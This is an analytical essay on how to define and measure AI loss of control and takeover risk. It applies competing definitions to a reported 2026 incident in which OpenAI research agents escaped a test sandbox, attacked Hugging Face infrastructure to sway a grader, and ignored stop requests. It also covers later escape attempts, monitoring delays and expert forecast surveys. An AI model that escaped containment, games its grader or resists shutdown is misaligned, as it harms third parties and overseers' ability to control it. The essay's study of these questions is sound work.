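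OpenAI describes agents interfering with each other's work and ignoring requests to stop, so this was not a single mind carrying out a plan either. Hägele and colleagues expect AI failures to look like industrial accidents, and the agents' confusion fits that expectation better than their persistence does. A group of agents can be poorly coordinated and still keep working in the same direction for days.

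These agents clearly knew they were in a test, and many reasoned at length about how it would be marked. It would be hard to call this kind of situational awareness implausible now, whatever the studies up to mid-2025 showed. The behaviour also resembles the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in the laboratory.

The incident also has problems of external validity. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the work, and Greenblatt (2026), in a summary for Redwood Research, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol did about 5%. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during this kind of evaluation. The tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. That is reassuring about ChatGPT, but less so about OpenAI's own research, where the most capable models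 run first.

The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and more than a thousand records of what the agents did and thought. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they call often unreliable, and they couldn't question the main model. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. Their remit excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and how training had produced the behaviour. A commenter discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for these terms and asked for the kind of access US investigators get after a plane crash.

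### The incident under each definition

People can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether it was a loss of control. The table applies the definitions from the previous section and the one from the review of experiments.

| Definition | Did the incident meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | No | There was a clear path to regaining control, which was to stop the tests |
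| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | No | Stopping them was neither impossible nor extremely costly |
| Singapore Consensus | No | A clear path existed |
| EU Code of Practice | Arguably | Nobody could reliably direct the agents, but the effect on the EU market may have been too small |
| California's SB 53 | No | Nobody reported a death or injury, though a separate clause on deceiving the developer might apply |
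| RAND | Yes, if the results could have been catastrophic | Oversight failed to constrain the agents for 11 days |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Yes | The agents went beyond their instructions |
| Stix and colleagues | No, only a deviation | The cost was presumably below $1.4 billion |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Not their definition, but level 4 of 5 on their warning scale | OpenAI could limit the harm once it noticed, but there was measurable harm |
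| Uuk and colleagues | Yes | During the attack, OpenAI neither predicted nor steered what the agents did |
| Takeover | No | The agents gained no decisive power over anyone's future |

The incident does not count as loss of control under any of the definitions that depend on recovery, because the agents were running on computers where OpenAI could stop them. But a clear path to regaining control is not much use to people who don't know they have lost it. The alert that led to the agents' discovery came on 19 July, 11 days after they re-established contact. None of these definitions takes into account how long it took anyone to notice, which would have been the most important factor if the agents had been pursuing a more harmful goal than a passing mark.

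The EU's answer is also uncertain because a company could reasonably have read the rules as being about its products. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company handles the risks covered by EU and California law, applies to its released models. It applies to internal models only in some cases, such as this one, where a model might get around oversight.

The incident also fits the definitions of both active and passive loss of control. The loss was active because the agents got around restrictions that people had put in place. It was also passive because people had means of oversight that they weren't using. OpenAI says that an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp how important that was. The company also had a system for monitoring models'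 reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. It estimates that the system's present version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

Under Gruetzemacher's distinction, the incident looks adversarial because the agents knowingly did something they were not supposed to do. Yet Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans; they saw the grader as their opponent.

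### What people called it

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", without saying that one had happened. In the same account, it describes models reaching a level that "could allow for real loss of control", which suggests that it has a higher threshold in mind. A spokesperson had earlier called the incident "unprecedented", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, used the same word, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build defences.

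Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the episode a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". A reader of the repost on the Effective Altruism Forum offered a less dramatic explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to finish a task, and that communicating and influencing the grader were useful ways to do it. That explanation fits with Cotra's view, because it is more or less what people who worry about instrumental convergence have been predicting.

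Sceptics mostly objected to how people described the incident. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He may well be right about the company's motives, but they don't change what the agents did. LeCun's complaint about badly designed sandboxes is largely fair, and OpenAI admits to weaknesses in its safeguards. But LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what they were asked is true only if that means getting a high score by any method. The agents' reasoning shows that at least some of them knew their instructions didn't cover attacking another company.

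Incidents at Anthropic would suit LeCun's description better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected the tests to the real internet. The harm was of the same kind as in the OpenAI case, but these cases are weaker evidence of what the models would knowingly do, because the models had been given false information about where they were.

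Anthropic's search for these cases shows that the number of known incidents depends on how the search is done. A scan of about 141,000 records found three incidents. In August, the company found a fourth in records that the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million records, sent 9.2 million of them for closer review, and found nothing else as serious.

### The September pause

OpenAI's next incident, on 20 September, was much milder. A research model that was supposed to be offline gained limited internet access during training and used a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

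According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers heard about it three minutes later. In July the equivalent had taken 11 days. Most definitions in the table would easily exclude the September event. It still counts under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, and perhaps under the review's definition, since OpenAI plainly failed to steer the model for a short time.

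The September incident was a great improvement in its consequences, but it is less encouraging as evidence about the model. 北京商报 reports that the model attempted the escape even though its training had already penalised this kind of escape. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) adds that the security upgrades made after July were insufficient. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports in its headline that a kill switch also failed. So OpenAI had become much better at noticing an escape, but it had not shown that it could reliably prevent one or that its models had stopped trying.

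OpenAI then decided to cut off internet access for frontier model training, according to an October report (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said that its strongest models now continually test the barriers around its research, and that a central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

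That is close to a claim about control that someone can check, because it specifies who is in control, over what, and how fast. But it lacks a success rate and the final condition. Stopping a model that is indifferent to being stopped took thirty-five seconds, and we can't infer from that how long it would take to stop one that had prepared for the order.

### Under control, or not yet able to escape

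A stair gate keeps a toddler safe until she learns to open it. The day before she learns, her parents might say they have the stairs under control, and nothing so far would prove them wrong.

AI companies' safety claims can have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low for three kinds of reason: the models probably lack the ability to do much serious harm unnoticed; severe misalignment is unlikely, or would do little harm; and safeguards would probably prevent the worst results. Any one of these could keep the risk low for now, but only the last two describe a model that is under control.

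METR reviewed this argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess agreed with Anthropic's that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

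The reason for a low risk matters because the risk is the chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, multiplied by the chance that it would try if it could and the chance that safeguards would fail.

| | Able | Would try | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk once fully able |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 50% | 50% | 0.25% | 25% |
| Model B | 50% | 1% | 50% | 0.25% | 0.5% |

The two models are equally safe today. When developers make both fully capable, the risk from Model A rises a hundredfold, while the risk from Model B only doubles. In practice, both risks would probably rise more, because a more capable model is also better at defeating safeguards.

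Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If an assessment always gives a "low" result when the risk is low, but also gives one 90% of the time when the risk is high, a "low" result should reduce that 20% only to about 18%. If the assessment wrongly gives a "low" result just 10% of the time when the risk is high, a "low" result should reduce the 20% to about 2%.

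METR describes its review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though METR says that the company redacted nothing and that the review's conclusions didn't change.

People can roughly test whether a model is under control or merely unable to escape. One way is to give it an apparent opportunity to escape, in a setting where it can do no harm, and see whether it tries. But a model that recognises the test may decline for that reason alone. Another way is to ask the developer which safeguards would still work against a model twice as capable. If the answer is "none that we have tested", safety currently depends on the model's limited ability.

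That ability is growing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. If they had, a developer that relies on its models' limits to keep risk low would be using the models to remove those limits.

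## Stating the risk as a question that can be given a probability

Anthropic and METR agree that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low in July 2026, while Christiano says the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. They could all be right, because Anthropic and METR were judging existing models and Christiano was talking mostly about models not yet built. To find out whether they disagree, someone would have to ask each of them for the probability of the same event by the same date, instead of "low" or "high", and the answers could still depend heavily on how the question was worded.

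### Three versions of one question

The best evidence on how wording affects the answers comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the responses of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those invited. AI Impacts asked them how likely various causes were to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each researcher saw at most one of three versions of the question.

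| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances" | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second median should be no higher than the first. The first event is human extinction caused by AI advances by any route, including helping a terrorist design a virus. The second is extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. It is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. One person who answered 5% to the first question and 10% to the second would be contradicting themselves.

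No individual researcher made this mistake, because each answered only one version. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the second group could have contained more pessimists only by chance. With groups this large, chance would produce a gap as large as 3.2 points between the means less than once in a hundred times. The much smaller 2022 survey also produced medians of 5% and 10%. The wording therefore probably caused most of the difference.

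One likely reason is that naming a cause makes an outcome easier to imagine. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described asking one group how likely a deadly flood was somewhere in North America, and another how likely a deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California was. The second group gave higher estimates, although every such flood in California is also a flood in North America. Some of the AI researchers may also have taken the second question to mean "*if* people can't control AI, how likely is extinction or disempowerment?" Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of losing control, and a one-in-three chance of extinction or disempowerment if that happens, should answer 10% to the question as written but 33% to the misread version.

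The choice between median and mean changes the result even more than the choice of version. The researchers who answered the first version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, as would five people who answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63%. "The typical researcher says 5%" and "researchers say 16% on average" are both accurate, but the second figure depends mostly on a worried minority.

Nearly all the respondents also answered a question in another format. Grace and colleagues told them to assume that AI would one day outperform people at every task, and to divide 100% among several outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave the extremely bad outcomes, "e.g. human extinction", an average of only 9%. This assumption should, if anything, raise the estimate, so people seem to give a disaster a lower probability when they also have to assign probabilities to the alternatives.

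### Sixty-nine years between tasks and occupations

Forecasts of when AI will surpass people are just as sensitive to definitions. Grace and colleagues defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of this by 2047. They defined "full automation of labor" as the point when machines can do the same for every occupation, and the forecast was a 50% chance of that by 2116.

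An occupation is made up of tasks, or is itself a complicated task. Once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had a similar gap of more than 60 years.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the two groups' answers differed. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that might be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a particular surgeon may make full automation seem further off. Some people may also have estimated when employers would replace workers, although both definitions were about what machines could do.

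Forecasts even depended on whether the question fixed the probability or the date. Respondents who named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away. Those who gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 20 or 50 years ahead, put the 50% point 34 years away.

These researchers have also been poor at predicting the pace of AI. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years, and AI systems were doing so within three. We can't tell from this whether their estimates of extinction are too low or too high, but it is a reason to treat the 5% as a record of opinion in 2023 rather than a measurement of the risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods mentions another survey in 2024, whose results were still unpublished in October 2025.

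The way a question is asked can sway people with less training in probability much further. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question came with examples of very unlikely events and their odds.

### Newer surveys and panels

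The newest figures come from the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, who answered a version of the first AI Impacts question before the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times the researchers' median. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" in brackets and offered ranges instead of a blank. But the audience had also chosen to attend an event on AI risk, and answered more than two years later than the researchers, so nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to the wording.

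In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the original question. Almost all named loss of control as the most likely cause. The models learned from human writing, so their 10% estimate is better evidence about that writing than about the risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026 about two kinds of disaster. The smaller is an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert thought this 62% likely, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

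The larger kind is an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. For this kind, the experts gave one answer for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and another for a world where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
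|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same panel in the same month therefore put the probability of an AI disaster by 2050 at either 62% or between 1% and 5%, depending on how bad the disaster had to be. None of these figures is the probability of a takeover. A takeover that left nine-tenths of people alive wouldn't count as the larger catastrophe, but a faulty weapons system that killed a billion people would, even if no AI had gained any power.

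Also in June, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported a survey of 272 experts by MIT researchers. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continued. The survey defined catastrophic harm by examples: more than 1 million deaths, or losses of more than $100 billion.

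Both panels use the $100 billion figure, but their thresholds for deaths differ by a factor of 20,000. The word "or" means that an event can qualify by meeting the dollar threshold alone, which is low, since $100 billion is a small fraction of one per cent of the world's annual output. This may explain why the MIT panel still put risks such as inequality and unemployment above 10% after assuming practical countermeasures.

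The two sets of answers are hard to reconcile. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave at most a one-in-four chance by 2031 of an event that needed far fewer deaths to count. The figures are consistent only if the 18 risks overlap heavily, as they would if one cyberattack counted under several headings. Adding up the risks on a list is therefore a bad way to estimate the total risk.

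The institute has had trouble with wording too. After it launched the panel in 2025, it corrected a figure in its first report, as readers point out under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Panelists had been predicting what share of the panel would later call AI progress rapid, but the report presented their answers as the probability of rapid progress. Someone sure that a quarter of the panel would call progress rapid, whatever happened, would answer 25% even if they thought rapid progress was impossible.

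### One set of beliefs, four risk figures

An invented example separates the effect of definitions from everything else. Imagine a researcher who divides the possibilities for this century as follows and never changes her mind:

- AI systems take over and humanity goes extinct: 1%
- AI systems take over but people survive: 3%
- people gradually and irreversibly lose their influence to AI, though no AI seizes power: 8%
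- people lose control of an AI system at great cost but then contain it: 30%
- none of these: 58%

Four journalists ask her about "the risk from AI", each with a different event in mind.

| What the journalist means | Outcomes that count | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | The first | 1% |
| AI systems seizing power | The first two | 4% |
| People permanently losing power to AI | The first three | 12% |
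| Any very costly loss of control | The first four | 42% |

A reader of the four headlines would think that experts disagree widely, but all four are based on the same views of one expert. Her answer to the AI Impacts question would be 12% if she regards gradual disempowerment as "similarly permanent and severe", and 4% if she doesn't. If she counts it as a slow kind of takeover, her figure for "takeover" also rises from 4% to 12%.

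Agreement on a number can be just as misleading. A colleague who puts 12% on extinction and nothing on the other disasters would also tell the third journalist 12%, but his probability of extinction is twelve times hers. In September 2026 CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported a figure close to the one Christiano gave two months later. The researcher's figure was for everyone dying, while Christiano's was for a takeover within a single year, which people might survive. Asking for a probability for every outcome, with the total adding up to 100%, avoids both problems.

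### Disagreement that survives an agreed definition

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them examine one another's reasons. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute's March 2024 report, describes a "concerned" group of experts and a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters. Both groups used the same definition of existential catastrophe, which covers human extinction and an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counts only if, starting before 2100, the world's annual output stays below $1 trillion, or its population below 1 million, for at least a million years.

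The concerned group's median forecast for such a catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 was 20%, about 170 times the sceptical group's 0.12%, even though the event and the deadline were the same. Neither group moved far towards the other, and Rosenberg (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, treats the project as a study of the limits of this kind of exercise. To go from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

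So a large factual disagreement remains after people agree on what the words mean. But the institute deliberately picked people who disagreed, so the gap doesn't show how far apart experts usually are.

The gap between the groups still depended on the question. When the institute asked for the chance that more than 60% of people would die within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, a ratio of 32 instead of 170. The groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) describes the sceptics' long-term worry as one of the surprises of the project. Much of the dispute may therefore be about how soon AI could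 do such harm, but the thousand-year question also covered more kinds of harm, so the two effects are hard to separate.

The agreed definition also excludes what many people mean by takeover. If AI systems ruled a booming economy and kept 5 million people alive, neither condition for a collapse would be met. A forecaster could think that outcome quite likely and still honestly answer 0.12%.

### Scoring "a high risk of an AI takeover"

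Christiano opened his lecture on 9 November 2026 with the warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He was more careful than most people who make such claims, because he immediately said what he meant by a takeover. In September he had warned in other terms, of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported. Before anyone could score the November sentence, he would have to settle several things:

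- **How high is "high"?** Wells reports that Christiano found this hard to say, but called a takeover "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. He hopes that governments will slow it down, and gave no figure for that case beyond calling the risk "exceptionally high".
- **Who has to be unable to stop the systems?** His examples were himself, a member of the audience and Donald Trump. A single citizen can't stop the banking system either, and nobody says it has taken over. The harder test is whether governments could stop the AI systems if they worked together.
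- **Does anyone have to try?** He described what would happen *if* people wanted to stop the systems. If nobody tries, judges would have to guess the result.
- **Whose goals are the systems pursuing?** If they obey one general and nobody else can stop them, a human has taken over.
- **Does the deadline apply to the takeover or to the point of no return?** By November 2029 AI systems might have made themselves impossible to remove without yet giving any orders.

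In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano described the risk for the coming year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", which would also fit an estimate of 5% or 20%. Constantin's headline gave this as "about 10%". Christiano added that the risk would be "significantly more" than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions.

The two forecasts are compatible. A steady risk of 10% a year comes to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, over three years. To reach 50% in three years, the yearly risk would have to be about 21%, which is roughly what "significantly more" than 10% at full speed might mean. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe" one in three if nobody slows down. That forecast would be easier to score than one about a takeover if he first said which tests a superintelligence has to pass.

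Suppose a forecaster settled every detail of the question, gave a takeover by November 2027 about a 10% chance, and none happened. That outcome would only slightly favour people who had said 1%, though they would feel vindicated. They had given it a 99% chance and he had given it about 90%, a ratio of 1.1 to 1. Even three years of full-speed AI development without a takeover would favour a forecast of 1% over one of 50% by only about 2 to 1. If a takeover did happen, there might be nobody free to publish the result. A useful set of questions therefore has to include some about earlier events, on which worried and sceptical people expect different results.

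### A checklist for writing the question

1. **Which systems?** Say whether the question covers one company's released models, its internal research models, or every AI system in the world, including modified copies. Say also whether many systems acting without a common plan can count together.
2. **Whose control?** Name the people who would lose it, such as a developer, a government or all governments acting together, and what they would no longer be able to do.
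3. **What threshold?** Give a number of deaths, a sum of money, a length of time or a list of institutions. If the thresholds are joined by "or", check whether the easiest one makes the others irrelevant.
4. **By when?** Give a date, and say whether the event has to begin or be complete by then.
5. **On what conditions?** Say whether the forecast assumes rapid progress, new laws or a pause, and what happens to it if the assumption turns out false.
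6. **Who decides?** Name the judges and the evidence they will use, and work through a borderline case in advance.

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put a 50% chance on the US, the UK or the EU restricting the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released them. The rule about first release decided a borderline case, since many people would have said that the government had restricted the models.

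A question about takeover that follows the checklist might read:

> Assume that no government pauses the training of advanced AI for more than six months before 9 November 2029. On that date, will AI systems be running the armed forces or electricity supply of a country of at least 50 million people, and have kept doing so for 90 days after the US and Chinese governments both tried to shut them down? Three named judges from different countries will decide the answer by majority vote, using public evidence.

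This question leaves out takeovers that nobody resists and takeovers that begin in a small country, so its probability will be lower than that of takeover in general. But two people who answer 5% and 40% will know that they disagree about what is likely to happen, rather than about what "takeover" means.

They could then add a question that will be answered sooner: by the end of 2027, will an AI system keep running for 30 days on computers its developer doesn't control, after the developer has publicly said it is trying to stop the system? If one of them says 40% and the other 2%, a "yes" would favour the first person's view by 20 to 1. A "no" would favour the second's by only about 1.6 to 1, so they would need "no" answers to several such questions to have strong evidence for that view.
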